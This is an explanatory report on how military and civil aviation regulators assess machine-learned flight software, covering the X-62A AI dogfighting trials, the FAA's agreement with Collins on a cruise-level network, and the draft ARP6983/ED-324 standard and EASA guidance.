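Paul and colleagues call an argument valid if evidence shows that all its premises are true. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Accurate test results on representative images would not show that a landing was safe if the permitted error was too large. Reviewers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the evidence.

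The main defense of safety arguments is that writing them down makes their assumptions easier to challenge. AVSI noted that conventional safety assessments rest on an unstated assumption that the process rules out dangerous design errors. GE's premise C1 may be impossible to prove, but a critic can see exactly what is missing. This helps only if reviewers look for counterexamples and have the authority to reject the argument.

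Reviewers may also disagree about the same evidence. In the Stuttgart study, the autoencoder classed 14% of new lamps as aged and 16.5% of aged lamps as new. The requirement for predicting lamp health allowed about 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives. The researchers accepted the higher rates because a new lamp might have a manufacturing defect and the aged lamps still worked. Another reviewer could reasonably conclude that the system did not meet its requirement.

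A fixed checklist would make every applicant answer the same questions, though it would not remove this disagreement. GE tries to get a similar benefit from standard premises and a glossary, which applicants adapt to their own systems. The team accepts that other sets of premises might also work, and the Stuttgart researchers divided the properties differently. The FAA would have to decide whether each new set was adequate before it could judge the evidence.

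There is also little evidence that such arguments make aircraft safer. Researchers have applied the Overarching Properties to several conventional systems, including an auxiliary power unit and software that keeps drones within a permitted area. For the drone software, they reused some of the existing evidence from conventional certification work. Studies like these show that engineers can write an argument for a system with good evidence behind it, but not that reviewers would reject a persuasive argument for a dangerous system.

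Conventional software has a long service record, and no network approved through the Overarching Properties has one, although supporters can reply that nobody has measured how much safety DO-178C adds either. Researchers could test the method before such a record exists by planting known faults in a network, its data and its requirements. One group of reviewers would use an assurance case and another a checklist, and the researchers would compare how many faults each group found and how many sound systems it wrongly rejected.

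## How the military tested learned pilots in flight

The Department of Defense approves its own aircraft, so it does not have to wait for the FAA to accept a safety argument. In December 2022 it began letting machine-learned agents, programs that choose their own actions from moment to moment, fly a modified F-16 fighter called the X-62A. Nobody had certified the agents, and Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flies the aircraft, said there was no "civil or military pathway to certify machine learning agents" for systems critical to flight, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

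### How the Air Force approves an aircraft for flight

Department of Defense policy requires an airworthiness assessment of every aircraft the department owns, operates or modifies, but each service sets its own assessment rules. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD 62-6*, an airworthiness authority must approve an aircraft before its first Air Force flight. Where applicable, engineers assess the aircraft against the criteria in the military handbook MIL-HDBK-516, which has a section on computer systems and software.

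The approval is either a Military Type Certificate or a Military Flight Release. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, both affirm that engineers assessed the aircraft against the required standards and that the appropriate authority accepted the remaining risk to aircrew, ground crew, passengers and other people. *AWB-160*, a U.S. Air Force bulletin from January 2022, adds that each approval must refer to documents identifying every configuration it covers, the intended use of each, any extra restrictions and the flight test plan, if there is one.

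A military official can therefore accept a risk that engineers have not removed. The policy requires aircraft to substantially meet the criteria before they enter service, so a test aircraft can fly without yet meeting that standard.

A safety pilot and an empty range can both make such a risk acceptable, because the pilot may be able to take over and prevent a crash, and the empty range limits the number of people a crash could hurt. Neither precaution makes the software less likely to make a mistake, so an approval that depends on them cannot extend to flights without them.

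In October 2022, five weeks before the first flights with AI, the U.S. Air Force told its program offices what to expect when using AI in safety-critical functions. Its guidance, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), mainly covers how to adapt the handbook's section on computers and software. It evidently did not settle the matter, since Valpiani remarked on the missing pathway in 2024.

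The Air Force has since made its approval process faster. A memorandum attached to the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 62-601* has the acquisition chain accept inherent design risks once, before first flight. Another, attached to the Air Force Test Center's *AFTCI 62-602*, allows the centre's own delegated engineers to issue flight releases for modifications that comply with the handbook. The centre, which was a partner in the X-62A trials, can now both release a modified aircraft and test it, which saves time but removes an outside check.

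### Learning to dogfight in simulation

The agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA started in 2019 to develop combat autonomy that pilots could trust. Its test problem was dogfighting, in which aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other to get into a firing position. DARPA first held a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials, and invited eight companies to build agents for it, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). In August 2020 the winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

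Developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method also used to train Boeing's collision-avoidance network. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, describes a variant called hierarchical reinforcement learning. Developers divide a dogfight into simpler tasks, each with its own rewards, and a separate program selects which task to perform at each moment.

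Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents taught themselves by running "billions" of simulations, in which they consistently beat human pilots. The simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Developers had to add one before live flights, since an agent trained without it might have tried a turn that would break a real wing.

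Before flight, each team tested its agent with simulated hardware, then with the real hardware connected to a simulation, and also in battles against computer-controlled opponents. According to Search, training for ACE could take years, although a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a new type of network from training to flight in six months.

The X-62A made the agents' job easier in two ways. First, the agents moved the same controls as a pilot (the stick, rudder and throttle), and the F-16's conventional flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The F-16 is by design too unstable for anyone to fly without that system. Second, the agents received the opponent's position and motion directly as fewer than about 100 numbers, so they did not have to find the opponent with a radar or camera.

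The second of these features limits what the trials can show about a runway network, because an agent with exact measurements of its opponent does not have to interpret images. Its inputs are like those of a collision-avoidance network. Search warns that real radar can give ambiguous ranges and that warning receivers can report nonexistent threats. The Air Force has since awarded a contract to fit the X-62A with a radar, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

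### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that using the X-62A let the agency skip its plan to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, which saved a year or more.

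According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared the flights with an AFRL programme whose agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents for ACE. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, and in several cases the two programmes flew their tests within hours of each other.

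By September 2023, ACE had made 21 test flights over three test periods. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Valpiani told reporters that engineers had loaded changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off. The crew could also switch between versions of an agent between engagements in flight, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

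In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and finally had the aircraft approach each other nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2 and puts the 21 flights before the dogfights. The Air Force's figures are probably more reliable.

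In 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. More recently, Lockheed Martin and students at the school tested agents built to evade missiles, and the company says its engineers developed and tested updates within hours. Another team flew a run-time safety filter on the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter completed all 14 test points, including deliberate attempts by the pilot to exceed the limits.

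### Safety trips and safety pilots

The X-62A's main protection was conventional software from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that the software's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers for AI in 2022 but left this system unchanged.

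Keeping the trips fixed made it practical to change the agents daily, because engineers could rely on the same protection whichever agent was flying. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the team rated every flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

The trips could not enforce everything the team wanted from an agent. The Department of Defense said the team developed new methods to train agents and to test whether they complied with rules on collisions, flight limits, weapons ranges and clear lines of fire. The team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", according to a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The evidence that an agent followed these rules therefore came from testing, which did not prove that it would follow them in every situation.

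A safety pilot can correct a mistake only if there is enough time. If the two aircraft's closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Kendall puts the best pilot's reaction time at a few tenths of a second, so a late turn by the agent would have left the safety pilot little time to recognise the danger and avoid it. The human pilot in the other F-16 could also have turned away, but would have had no more time.

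*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines how these protections could work together in a hypothetical test, in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A monitor watches both aircraft and the network's output, and intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the wingman inside a permitted area. Safety trips limit the test further, and a pilot on board can take over at any time. The analysis was meant to find design requirements before anyone built the system, while it was still easier to change.

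### Problems in flight and measures of safety

DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from simulation. In one case, an agent closed in too aggressively when it was about to fire its gun. Pilots suggested a rule that linked its closing speed to its distance from the target. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, engineers added this rule to the training, and the agent became more precise and safer in later flights. This account comes from the product's developer and does not include measurements.

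Officials were more willing to discuss safety than combat results. Citing national security, they would not say how many fights the AI won or lost. Kendall had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in the tests as DARPA had structured them, but he did not say whether he meant simulations or live flights.

Valpiani defined trust in an agent as its compliance with the established norms for air combat training while achieving its objectives. The agents did well by this measure, breaking none of the training rules in the 21 flights. The rules exist because mock dogfights are dangerous, and dozens of F-16s and F/A-18s have collided in them over the past few decades.

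The programme also measured whether pilots trusted the AI. In L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, an agent handled the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle, and sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. These measurements can show whether pilots relax when an agent is flying, but they may also relax when the agent is unsafe.

The table compares the official statements about the flights with the further information that an outside reviewer would need.

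| Subject | What officials reported | What a reviewer would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Training rules | No violations | How often agents came close to one |
| Human override | Safety pilots never used the switch during the dogfights | How often the automatic trips disconnected an agent |
| Software changes | More than 100,000 lines over 21 flights | Flying time for each version |
| Simulation | Some differences from live flight | The size of the differences and whether they made flight more dangerous |

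The number of automatic trips matters most. Finishing the dogfights without a pilot touching the switch would be evidence of a well-behaved agent only if the agent never reached a limit. An agent that the trips disconnected 50 times could also finish that way, but this would show that the trips worked.

### The National Academies' study of AI testing

In the same month as the dogfights, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study of how the Air Force tests AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) credits the service with 75 years of rigorous testing, supported by trained staff, steady funding and dedicated test organisations. But the National Academies committee found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the same rigour as other weapons, according to Federal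 News Network. The service had built its test system for physical weapons. The committee considered the problem common to federal agencies.

Blatt (2023) reports in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* that the committee recommended immediate and sustained investment in staff, digital infrastructure, experiments, test methods and suitable standards. The X-62A trials do not contradict the committee's findings, because they depended on one heavily modified aircraft and on specialists from dozens of organisations. Search estimates that DARPA's progress cost tens of millions of dollars, and considers the X-62A too slow and expensive for preparing more than 1,000 combat drones.

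Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include an official from the Pentagon's operational test office, also point out that many of AI researchers' testing methods do not suit defence programmes. In these programmes, one organisation develops the system and another tests it, so a government tester may not have the training data or be able to examine the network's weights. On the X-62A, developers and testers worked as one team and corrected problems within hours. Working this closely helped them improve the agents, but it is poorly suited to judging a finished system independently.

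### DARPA's search for mathematical guarantees

DARPA has since started a programme to work on the theory needed for such a judgement. It announced the programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), in 2024, with Patrick Shafto as manager, and asked for proposals by August of that year. It wanted ways to assess and understand AI that would support mathematical guarantees about performance. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* cites insufficient insight into when and why AI systems show particular capabilities as the reason for the programme.

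The programme combines theory with measurement. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the programme's testing, which includes developing a toolkit for evaluating AI (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

AIQ mainly concerns generative AI, such as large language models, but its methods could help with aircraft if they led to tighter guarantees than existing generalisation bounds. Such guarantees would be harder to apply in combat, because the opponent chooses many of an agent's inputs and has good reason to choose unusual ones.

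### Combat drones with no pilot on board

The Air Force is now testing the aircraft that ACE helped prepare for, uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Both companies received production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

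When nobody is on board, a human supervises from the ground or from another aircraft. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a YFQ-42A flight of more than four hours in which the crew switched on the autonomy software from a ground console and an operator sent it mission-level commands. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A general instructions, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. Both forms of supervision depend on a radio link, and the supervisor cannot feel the aircraft's motion or grab the stick.

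Air Force units have also started testing the drones outside conventional flight trials. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the CCA Experimental Operations Unit refuelled YFQ-44As, rearmed them with inert missiles and flew them near crewed aircraft. Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre observed and collected data through a "rapid operational-testing process", according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The drones were due to join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag, Trevithick reported in September in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026). By December a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay, according to Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

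The risk is easier to accept when a drone has no crew, because a crash over an empty range may hurt nobody. That benefit is lost when the drone flies beside an F-22, because its mistakes can endanger the F-22's pilot. It is also unclear how much these flights show about machine learning, because the accounts describe the software as autonomous, a term that covers both learned agents and conventional programs that follow if-then rules.

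### Fewer people in the Pentagon's test office

While the Air Force was preparing the drones' first flights, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in a memo dated 27 May 2025. The office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing, which establishes whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It reports to lawmakers every year on major weapons programmes.

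The office had 94 staff: 82 civilians and 12 military. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the memo reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The order also ended the office's contractor support.

Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense (2025), he said these functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

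Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the reduction dangerous and said there was no evidence that the department had assessed its effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will waste far more money than the reduction saves.

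The cuts leave fewer people outside the services who can question a test result. This matters more for AI than for conventional weapons, because less than two years earlier the National Academies had found the Air Force's own methods for testing AI inadequate. Each service still grants airworthiness for itself.

### What flight experience can contribute to civil approval

The main argument for flight experience is that it reveals problems nobody thought to simulate, such as the agent that closed in too fast for its gun. Flying also tests the whole aircraft, including delays and sensor errors that a simulation may leave out. Kohler reports that the Air Force expects the work to support safer AI in commercial aviation too.

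The X-62A also gives civil aviation engineers a practical way to collect this experience. They could fly an unproven runway network on a test aircraft with fixed, conventional safety limits and a pilot ready to take over, and retrain the network between flights. This would fit the FAA's incremental approach.

The flights are weak evidence, however, that a learned system is safe enough to approve. By the 3/p rule, 21 flights without a violation support only the claim that fewer than about one flight in seven would have one. That claim also assumes the software stayed the same, but engineers were changing it almost every day.

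Military test programmes and airlines also accept very different risks. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous mistake per flight hour, and the safety trips and pilot together fail to correct 1 in 10,000 of these mistakes. A test programme with 30 hours of flying would have about a 0.3% chance of losing the aircraft, which a military authority might well accept. At the same failure rate, an airline fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would lose 1,000 aircraft a year. This loss rate is 100,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner.

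Safety pilots on test flights are also a better backup than an airline could count on, because they know the software may fail, prepare for each manoeuvre and watch for trouble throughout a short flight. A civil system that lands an aircraft when its pilots are incapacitated has no pilot to take over. The X-62A's trips hand control to a person, so a civil version for that use would also need software that could complete the landing after a trip.

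Secrecy makes it harder for civil engineers to use even the evidence that exists. But officials justified the secrecy by citing the win-loss record, and the Air Force could probably publish the number of trips per flight hour without revealing who won the dogfights.

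## From research to approval: the evidence the FAA accepts

The military can accept the risk of an unproven network for a few test flights, but a company selling civil avionics has to show that its equipment will comply with the regulations on every flight. Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on how to show this for one small neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. This network is the clearest public example of a learned component going through the FAA's civil process.

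### The cruise-level adviser

An aircraft's most economical altitude depends on factors such as its weight, the wind and the air temperature, and generally rises as the aircraft burns fuel. Conventional software can calculate it but needs a lot of computation to do so. Collins instead used a compact neural network in a function called Recommended Cruise Level.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a low-criticality function. The network only advises and the pilot decides, so it needed only design assurance level D. A poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. The company trained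 the network and then froze it, so the same input always gives the same output.

The company started the process by submitting a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- **Design and intended use:** the network's architecture and its operational design domain.
- **Training:** where the data came from, how engineers selected them, and which tools and settings they used.
- **Performance:** test results showing that the trained network met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

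The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA still required it to meet its assigned level in full.

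Agreement on a means of compliance comes before approval of the equipment. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the network has entered service or gives the error limits the FAA accepted. Another company can therefore learn from them what kinds of evidence to submit, but not how good the results have to be.

The case was also technically easy because the network replaces an existing calculation, so engineers can work out the right answer for any combination of inputs and compare it with the network's. Developers of the collision-avoidance networks could make the same comparison because they had a table to copy. Developers of a runway network have no such reference, so they cannot learn from the agreement with Collins how to prove that their images are representative.

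### Six things to measure

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The table gives the FAA's definitions, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, with invented figures for a cruise-level network.

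| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | The data give 37,000 feet and the network gives 36,800, so it is 200 feet out |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs for inputs inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The network recommends a suitable altitude for a normal weight, but could recommend anything if a fault makes the weight read zero |
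| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the network is 300 feet out on average |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | After 3,000 new cases with no error above 1,000 feet, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 case in 1,000 exceeds that error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | An extra 100 kilograms of fuel lowers the recommendation by tens of feet, not thousands |
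| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the whole range of valid inputs | The data include heavy aircraft in hot air as well as light aircraft in cold air |

Precision is a network's error on the modelling data, and expected error is the same measure on new data. If a network is off by 200 feet on the modelling data and 2,000 feet on new flights, it has memorised its examples and generalises badly.

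When applicants write a sensitivity requirement, they should apply the limit to the network's output before rounding. Suppose air traffic rules allow the aircraft to cruise at 35,000 or 37,000 feet, and the software rounds the network's output to the nearer of the two. Adding 100 kilograms might lower the output by only 30 feet, from 36,010 to 35,980, but the rounded advice would drop by 2,000 feet even though the network is working correctly.

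The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the everyday meaning. It covers Daedalean's system tracking a river with two bridges while the aircraft was cruising, because the system was designed for landing approaches. But a bad answer to an ordinary input counts only as an error, and a low average error does not rule out a large one. If a network gave 9,999 perfect recommendations and one that was 20,000 feet out, its average error would be 2 feet. The applicant would need a separate requirement for the largest error, or for how often large errors occur.

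These measures are easier to apply to the cruise-level adviser than to a camera system, most clearly when checking that the data are complete. If the adviser's data contain no heavy aircraft in hot air, engineers can run the old calculation for those conditions and add the results. A developer whose runway data contain no snow has to photograph snow-covered runways, and cannot list every other condition that may be missing.

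### A development cycle for trained models

The agreement with Collins covers one function from one company. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard that any applicant could use. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee includes manufacturers, regulators and university researchers, and has already published a statement of concerns about existing standards and a taxonomy of terms.

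The draft adds a layer between designing a system and writing its software. This layer covers the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure the constituent as a single unit. In the runway system that General Electric studied, the constituent would include the software that reduces each camera image to 128 numbers. In its safety argument, the company left that software for others to assure.

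For a cruise-level network, the extra cycle would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the constituent's requirements, such as a maximum difference from the full calculation, and decide how the model and its data processing fit together.
2. They collect and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They build, train and optimise the model.
4. They check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data, the data processing and the trained model meet their own requirements.
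5. Programmers implement the model under DO-178C, or under DO-254 if it runs in dedicated electronics. Neither standard changes.
6. Engineers check that the model still performs as it did after training, now that it is part of the aircraft's system.

Tests of an individual piece of software can show that the code matches its description, but they cannot replace the last step. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can compare the implemented model with the trained one only after integration.

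The committee described the draft to the FAA in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue of the standard covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and that do not change in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic equipment, but leaves out information security and human factors.

The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. A network that stays within its permitted error rate would therefore count as correct even though it makes mistakes. This resolves the conflict with conventional assurance, which tries to remove every design error, but the system's safety then depends on whether the threshold is right.

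Developers still have to assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The limit excludes a runway network that is an aircraft's only source of position in fog. The standard remains useful with this limit, because level C is the minimum for a network working behind a level A monitor.

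The committee has not published the standard, and the target date has moved several times. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, named after its half of the committee, gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August, the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot that had ended in April, and had just opened a separate EUROCAE consultation. EUROCAE's *Broadcast 24* (2026), an April newsletter, gave a target of the third quarter of 2026, although the committee had by then worked to resolve all the comments from members who did not agree with the draft. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

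The companion report on use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. If both dates hold, the first applicants will have to use the standard for six months without the committee's worked examples. A report on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the X-62A's agents, has the same target date.

### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers make a model and puts too little emphasis on evaluating the model they deploy. The standard's supporters want one process that regulators everywhere accept. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the committee's goal is for the authorities to recognize the standard as a means of compliance.

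The precedent is DO-178C, which an international committee wrote and which both the FAA and EASA accept. A manufacturer can develop avionics software once and use the same evidence with both agencies. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, argue that without a similar agreement for machine learning, companies would have to repeat their certification work. They think the added cost would probably rule out the technology. All three companies would gain from a common process, but duplicated work is still a real cost.

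SAE International and EUROCAE also defend the process on safety grounds. Its objectives get stricter as the effect of a failure becomes more serious, it excludes systems that learn in service, and it leaves the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft in place.

Part of the disagreement is about who is responsible for what. In the draft standard, learning assurance means establishing confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors made in developing the model. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on AI, uses the term differently in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, assigning learning assurance to the developers of the training software. Under this division, the model's developers are responsible for its functionality and behaviour, the implementers for the software on the aircraft, and the applicant for the aircraft's safety. Evidence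 that the training software worked correctly would therefore not show that the network it produced was good enough.

Daedalean's project gives the FAA's objection some support. Its developers followed a W-shaped process like the one in the draft, and their network still generalised poorly to new runways. However, they discovered the problem by using separate data that the process required them to hold back.

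Measurements of a finished model can mislead a reviewer who does not know how the developers obtained them. Suppose a test passes an inadequate network by chance one time in 20. A developer who trains 20 inadequate networks and tests each on fresh data has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). The successful network's results would look the same as those of a network that passed on the first attempt, and a reviewer could learn about the other 19 only from the development records.

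Relying on measurement is also easiest to justify at level D, where a failure-free test long enough to support the permitted failure rate is practical. At level C, the test would take about a hundred times as long, so an applicant would probably also need some confidence in the process.

The two approaches partly overlap. The draft standard includes requirements for the trained model's performance, and judging the FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, requires knowing how developers collected the data. The FAA could accept the standard and add its own measurements of the deployed model. An applicant would then do more work than under either approach alone, but could use much of the evidence in both Europe and the United States.

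The AIA, the US manufacturers' trade association, instead wants regulators to evaluate machine learning by its role in the overall system and not to regulate the model itself. It also opposes holding machine learning to stricter safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. Ford argued similarly at the conference that a pilot does not care whether a function uses a neural network or conventional software.

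It is reasonable to hold AI systems to the same safety requirements as conventional systems, but the same evidence may not be enough to show that they meet them. The FAA's position is that assurance of AI systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance.

### Europe's approach

EASA began by writing general guidance, while the FAA has concentrated on individual projects. EASA also handles early applications case by case, through special conditions and documents called certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had already applied this way and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

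EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people, separately from design assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems provide advanced automation. The cruise-level adviser would probably be Level 1, because it only makes recommendations.

In its guidance, EASA demands several things that are not on the FAA's list. One is explainability, which means giving people understandable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results. For the cruise-level adviser, this might mean displaying the expected fuel saving beside the recommended altitude. EASA also expects systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. It also wants applicants to quantify how well a model generalises, which is difficult for large networks because many of the theoretical bounds are too loose to be useful.

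EASA will not initially accept machine-learning constituents that contain level A or B items, citing limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. It plans to revisit the limit as those techniques improve. Like the FAA, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. A developer seeking a lower level for a monitored network would therefore have to justify it by what the monitor does.

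Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no equivalent ban in the United States, where applicants start with low-criticality functions and the FAA decides each case. A company could propose a level A network to the FAA, but it would have no agreed method for showing that the network was safe, so the practical difference is small for now. It could grow if the FAA and an applicant settled a level A or B case before EASA lifted its limit.

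EASA is also further along in writing general rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or work cooperatively with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

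In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third version of its technical guidance. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems. The draft therefore covers more types of AI than either the proposed regulations or the first issue of the industry standard.

According to EUROCAE, Europe's proposed regulations already refer to ED-324, so each delay to the standard also affects those regulations. EASA has told the committee it is concerned about the timing. It has also set conditions for recognising the standard. Among other things, the standard must continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems and must reflect practices from a wide range of companies and projects.

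To reduce duplicated work further, Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using the existing aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union, under which each side could accept the other's findings. They also propose joint pilot projects and more detailed public guidance for common uses of machine learning. Publishing the terms of the cruise-level agreement, without Collins's confidential data, would be a useful start because it would show other applicants what error limits the FAA accepted.

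## What the agencies' research plans leave out

The cruise-level adviser was an easy case. The FAA needs research results before it can decide what evidence to accept for a network that processes camera images. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA listed the research it wanted and set dates for most of it. The last of those dates passed in June 2026.

### The FAA's timetable

The table covers the AI assurance research that has a date and the policy papers due over the same period. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear whether the FAA has produced the result.

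| Item | What the FAA planned | Due | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Compare different ways of training a network and identify when each is suitable | End of 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Aberrant behaviour | Collect the types of unexpected behaviour that learned systems show | End of 2025 | Partly delivered |
| System testing | Assess ways of testing a whole system without examining the network inside it | End of 2025 | Unconfirmed |
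| Run-time assurance | Evaluate digital twins as monitors of AI in operation | End of 2025 | Partly delivered |
| Numerical methods | Assess ways of analysing a network's performance during and after training | Mid-2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early | Draft by end of 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Policy memo | List the points an applicant and the FAA should discuss first | Draft by end of 2024 | Unconfirmed |
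| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy for particular uses of machine learning | Early 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The two partly delivered items both come from FAA-funded studies that began before the roadmap. The FAA wanted a list of the ways learned systems in general could fail, but General Electric's engineers listed only some of the ways one runway network could. The contract study published in June 2026 dealt with real-time monitors, but it is unclear whether anyone has done the evaluation of digital twins.

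The unconfirmed research may still exist. The FAA did not specify in the roadmap what form the results would take, and some may have stayed inside the agency. The FAA could also have issued both policy drafts before 28 September 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on that date, but the page covers only drafts open for comment at the time.

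The position papers depend on industry as much as on the FAA. The agency planned to base each one on what several issue papers about the same kind of use had in common, so it cannot generalise from the Collins agreement alone.

The FAA names five further research needs but gives none of them its own line in the timetable. They include a better understanding of generalisation, ways to explain a model's output, and the step from advisory systems to safety-critical ones. An applicant who wants to use the runway network for automatic landings therefore cannot tell when the FAA expects to have the research needed for approval.

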